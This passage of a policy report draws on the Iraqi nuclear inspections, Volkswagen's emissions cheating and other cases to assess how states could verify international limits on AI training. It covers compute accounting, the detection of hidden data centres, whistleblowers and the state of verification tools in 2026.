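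Governments now began to share intelligence. Overhead images led inspectors to an army barracks, where Iraq obstructed their search for equipment removed from another site. After a high-level UN mission to Baghdad, Iraq issued its third declaration on July 7, 1991, admitting to a uranium enrichment programme but still calling its nuclear work peaceful. The head of the IAEA reported that the sixth inspection team found documents that autumn proving Iraq was far along in developing an implosion bomb.

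Even then, Iraq kept some things back. It did not admit until 1995 that its centrifuge programme had been at Rashdiya, a suburb of Baghdad, and not at Tuwaitha as it had declared. The IAEA had long suspected this but needed four years of unusually intrusive inspections to get confirmation.

Between 1991 and 1993 the IAEA's governing bodies affirmed that existing agreements already gave it the right and the duty to check that states' declarations were complete. Inspectors had mostly lacked the means to do this. The Additional Protocol of 1997, which Hirsch (2004) says was prompted by Iraq, expanded those means. According to *The IAEA Additional Protocol* (Asculai, 2002), it requires states to declare many more details, widens inspectors' access and allows them more techniques. For example, states must report on uranium mines and the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and inspectors can swab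 surfaces for traces of nuclear material.

The extra details that countries declare under the IAEA's Additional Protocol help because inspectors can check them against one another. If a country makes centrifuge parts but declares no enrichment plant, it has to explain what the parts are for. But the protocol binds only states that choose to accept it, and a country planning a secret programme has a good reason to decline.

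### Volkswagen's clean diesel

According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, Volkswagen falsely assured customs officers that each of nearly 590,000 imported diesel cars met American environmental rules, and it advertised the cars to buyers as "clean diesel". It also hid the cars' software from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which has to certify every model.

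In 2006 the company's engineers began work on a diesel engine for the American market. When they could not make one that both met the new limits on nitrogen oxides and appealed to buyers, they wrote software to cheat the test. The software recognised the published pattern of speeds used in official tests and ran the car's full emissions controls during them. On the road the car emitted up to 40 times the limit. Staff argued about this at a meeting, and the head of engine development told them to go ahead. In 2014 the company made the software better at recognising tests and installed the new version in existing cars, telling customers that the update would fix problems with durability and emissions.

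The people who found the discrepancy were not looking for wrongdoing. According to a timeline by CAFEE (2019), the engine research centre at West Virginia University, a nonprofit called the International Council on Clean Transportation wanted to show European lawmakers that low-emission diesels were feasible. It hired the centre to test three diesel cars on American roads. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the award at about $69,000.

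*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers put a portable instrument in each of three diesel cars in spring 2013 and drove them on five routes in California, including city streets, a highway and a mountain road. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. The third generally stayed at or below the limit, except on the mountain road. *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) confirms that both high emitters were Volkswagens.

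The researchers also had the two Volkswagens tested in a state laboratory, where both emitted about half the limit or less. Because these were the same cars, a fault in them could not easily explain their higher emissions on the road. Cold engines, which pollute more, could not easily explain them either, because the road tests began with the engines warm.

Thompson and colleagues warned that their conclusions applied only to the three cars. They had found a discrepancy but not its cause, so Volkswagen could offer innocent explanations. The company recalled cars in December 2014 and gave regulators data that pointed to mechanical problems. The California Air Resources Board tested cars itself and asked increasingly specific questions. Regulators would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 models without an explanation, and the company admitted the cheating on September 3, 2015, almost sixteen months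 after the university's final report. The Los Angeles Times (2017) put the company's total cost at about $21 billion.

A settlement later required Volkswagen to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable instrument.

### Where the years went

| Case | From the start of the deception to the first outside evidence | From that evidence to an admission |
|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk | Less than a year, from the leak to Western press reports | About 12 years, to Yeltsin's remark |
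| Iraq | About ten years, from the early 1980s to the inspections of 1991 | About two months, to the third declaration |
| Volkswagen | About five years, from the first sales to the road tests | More than two years |

The Soviet Union quickly came under suspicion, but nobody could make it open the site. Iraq hid its programme for much longer, then gave way within weeks because it had lost a war and inspectors could go almost anywhere. Volkswagen couldn't sell a car without its regulators' approval, but they had no reason to use that power until somebody tested the cars on the road.

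States verifying an AI agreement would need early evidence to identify which buildings to inspect. They would also need the right to enter those buildings, even if they had better sensors.

### When inspectors confirmed that Iraq had disarmed

Iraq is also a case where inspectors reached the right answer. In a statement republished by the Acronym Institute, the IAEA reported that no key nuclear disarmament issues remained outstanding as of December 1998. Its findings did not conflict significantly with the full declaration Iraq had submitted in 1996 and later supplemented. It found no sign that Iraq could still produce a useful amount of weapons material, though it listed some remaining questions about the past.

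Inspectors left that month and returned in November 2002. They found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, but the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, partly because they believed Iraq was rebuilding it. American investigators who then searched Iraq concluded that the programme had ended in 1991.

The inspectors were right because they had spent seven years comparing Iraq's account with documents, equipment and sites, on terms few undefeated countries would accept. They still failed to persuade the governments that mattered most. Even when inspectors search thoroughly and find no sign of a violation, a government determined to doubt them can always point to places they haven't searched.

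### Declaring chips and what they do

No treaty yet limits the AI models that states or their companies may train. Most proposals for one rely on chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task much as the IAEA learned to. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared models came from the declared training and have the required properties, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre.

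Inspectors could check a known data centre by accounting for all of its computing time. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips and runs for 30 days, which makes 300,000 chip-days. The developer says its training runs used 240,000 of them. Inspectors would rerun randomly chosen pieces of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, to check that the results match. They would then use power meters to check whether the chips were idle for the other 60,000.

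If they weren't, the missing time could matter a great deal. The H100, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of computing power, might perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training. At that rate, 60,000 chip-days amount to about 2 × 10^24 operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations.

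The draft calls for continuous on-site checks and for reruns of declared work. If inspectors can't establish what some chips are doing, the owner must switch them off. But the draft also suggests that foreign inspectors might get less physical access to sites that are sensitive for national security, and states would probably insist on such a clause. Compound 19 was that kind of site, so technical checks there would have to make up for the inspectors' reduced access.

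### Finding a hidden data centre

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that they focus more on controlling known chips than on finding hidden ones. The same imbalance let Iraq's programme go unnoticed, although the drafters have a reason for this focus, since methods for known sites are easier to design.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which used public records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch had identified the locations of only 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million chips to their owners, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

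Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment, but small ones look like ordinary buildings. The last column below assumes the same speed per chip as in the example above.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for such a small building | 3 days |
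| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 4 weeks |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | 10 months |

A container's worth of chips could therefore break the draft treaty's limit within a year. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an automatic classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below it. They acknowledge that this is a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. Owners can also make a site harder to find by building it underground or next to a power plant. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

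A higher limit would be easier to enforce. Even 10,000 chips would need about eight years to reach 10^27, the limit used in two of the eight proposals. But as training methods improve, developers can build equally dangerous models with less computing, so the limit would have to fall over time and detection would get harder.

Limits on research would be even harder to verify, because some research uses too few chips for satellites to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that researchers used fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing to develop about half the new methods behind two leading models.

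### People who know

Inspectors could not reveal the Soviet programme, but former staff did, so most AI proposals include whistleblowing and staff interviews. Scher suggests secure reporting channels, rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. One model is the American programme for reporting financial fraud, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit.

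Biopreparat also shows the limits of relying on insiders to report violations. It employed thousands of people, but more than a decade passed before a senior employee defected. An AI project might need far fewer staff, especially if AI systems do most of the research, and so have fewer potential whistleblowers.

Baker and colleagues count six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data moving between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. As an invented example, if each layer had a 50% chance of catching a violation and they were fully independent, all six would miss it 1.6% of the time. Without the three technical layers, the chance of a miss would rise to 12.5%. It would rise to 25% if a security service also intimidated staff so well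 that whistleblowing and interviews always failed together.

### What exists today

| Part of a verification system | Closest precedent | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations of chips and data centres | Declarations to the IAEA | Some national rules, no international register |
| Satellite images and other intelligence | Overhead images of Iraq | In use, but weak for small or hidden sites |
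| Inspections of data centres | IAEA inspections; the New START treaty's 18 a year | Occasional export-control checks, no right to inspect a rival's sites |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Soviet defectors; the Chemical Weapons Convention | Methods ready, no international programme |
| Data taps, power sensors and reruns | IAEA seals on nuclear material | Research and pilot projects |
| Reporting built into chips | Nvidia chips that detected cryptocurrency mining | Not yet secure enough for a treaty |

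Most of the checks already in operation are part of American export controls. Since November 16, 2026, overseas data centres that serve companies in countries including China and Russia have had to identify their end users, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). American agents and Singapore police have also carried out on-site checks at Megaspeed, a computing company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Inspectors could learn from these measures how to trace chips, but one country imposes them on others, and they give China no way to check on American data centres.

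The two governments have discussed a mechanism for warning each other of serious AI incidents. It was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Such a mechanism would rely on each side to declare its own incidents, with no check on whether the declarations are complete.

Some verification technology is moving out of the laboratory. Amodo, a hardware company, is building a pilot system for rerunning declared work, which it describes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a way to record the data that enters and leaves a group of AI chips, although inspectors would need further tools to tell from the record whether the work was allowed. Harack and colleagues wrote in *Verification for International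 AI Governance* (2025) that states could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the technical layers until there is much more progress.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and that state can't refuse. According to Scher, no country has ever done so. An accusation hurts the accuser if inspectors find nothing, so an AI treaty might do better to schedule some surprise inspections by lottery, so that no country has to accuse another.

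Detecting violations quickly matters more for AI than it did in the earlier cases. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development during which computing power keeps growing. The longer the pause lasts, the less time a secret project needs to catch up with the frozen frontier, and the less time other countries have to respond. In one example, the conditions for cooperation hold only through month 18.9, though the exact figure depends on the model's assumptions. More than two years passed between the first road tests of Volkswagen's cars and the company's admission, and a similar delay could outlast an AI agreement.

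*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) recommends exercises in which one team looks for ways to evade verification and another tries to catch it. Allied countries could do this with real buildings before anyone signs a treaty. One country could hide a cluster of 1,000 chips, and the others could look for it using satellites, electricity records and customs data. The exercise would show whether they can find the cluster and how long it takes.
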